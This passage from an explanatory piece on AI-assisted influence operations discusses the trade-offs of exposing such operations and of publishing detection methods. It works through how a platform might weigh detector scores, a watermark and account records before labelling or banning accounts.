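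Exposure warns readers, lets other platforms search for the same operator, and may lead governments to impose sanctions. Meta says on its *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* page that it shares its findings about the networks it removes. But exposure may have little effect on a determined operator. Meta named the companies behind Doppelganger in December 2022, and people connected with the campaign were still using OpenAI's models to write comments 17 months later.

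Publicity can also help an operation that nobody had noticed. The Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020, rates operations from one to six by how far their messages spread beyond the accounts that started them. An operation in the lowest category stays on one platform and reaches nobody outside its own community. If the 20 election posts had 40 readers in total, a newspaper story about them would give them a much larger audience.

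If an accuser keeps the whole method secret, readers can't check the accusation, but publishing every detail shows operators how to avoid detection. For example, the phrase search that exposed the fox8 botnet is easy to defeat now that it is publicly known. A workable compromise is to publish the posts, error rates, alternative explanations considered and confidence level, and to show the sensitive signals only to independent reviewers who can state whether they agree. A method that works only while it is secret is a poor basis for naming anyone, because the accused can't test it.

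### Deciding the case of the election account

If a detector flags 17 of 20 posts from an account, and the account's average score is higher than that of every one of 300 comparison accounts, the platform should send the account to a reviewer, who looks for signs of a false identity or coordination. If the reviewer finds none, the platform should leave the posts up without a label. A journalist who has only the detector result shouldn't name the account, because it may belong to a private voter who uses a chatbot and has broken no rule.

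Now suppose the pooled posts also test positive for Anthropic's watermark and the profile photo is a stock picture. A false positive from the detector is now very unlikely to explain all the evidence, but the author could still be a voter who writes in Polish and has Claude translate, and people use stock photos for innocent reasons. The platform can ask the account holder to verify that a real person runs the account. If its terms require labels on AI text, it can label the posts as processed by an AI system. Anyone who reports the watermark publicly should likewise claim only that Claude processed the text, and should note that the watermark doesn't identify the customer.

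In the strongest case, platform records connect the account to 11 others through a shared phone number and a marketing agency's logins. Each of the 12 profiles claims to belong to a different local voter, and the AI provider's records show that a customer of the same agency generated the posts shortly before they appeared. The platform can then ban all 12 accounts for deception, citing the shared phone number and false identities, and let the agency appeal. The same grounds would justify a ban if the agency's staff had written the posts themselves.

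Naming the agency in public should wait for a source outside the two companies, such as an invoice or a former employee, and for the agency's reply. Naming the candidate who benefits requires proof that the campaign ordered the posts, because the agency's client could instead be a donor acting alone or a rival who expected the network to be exposed.
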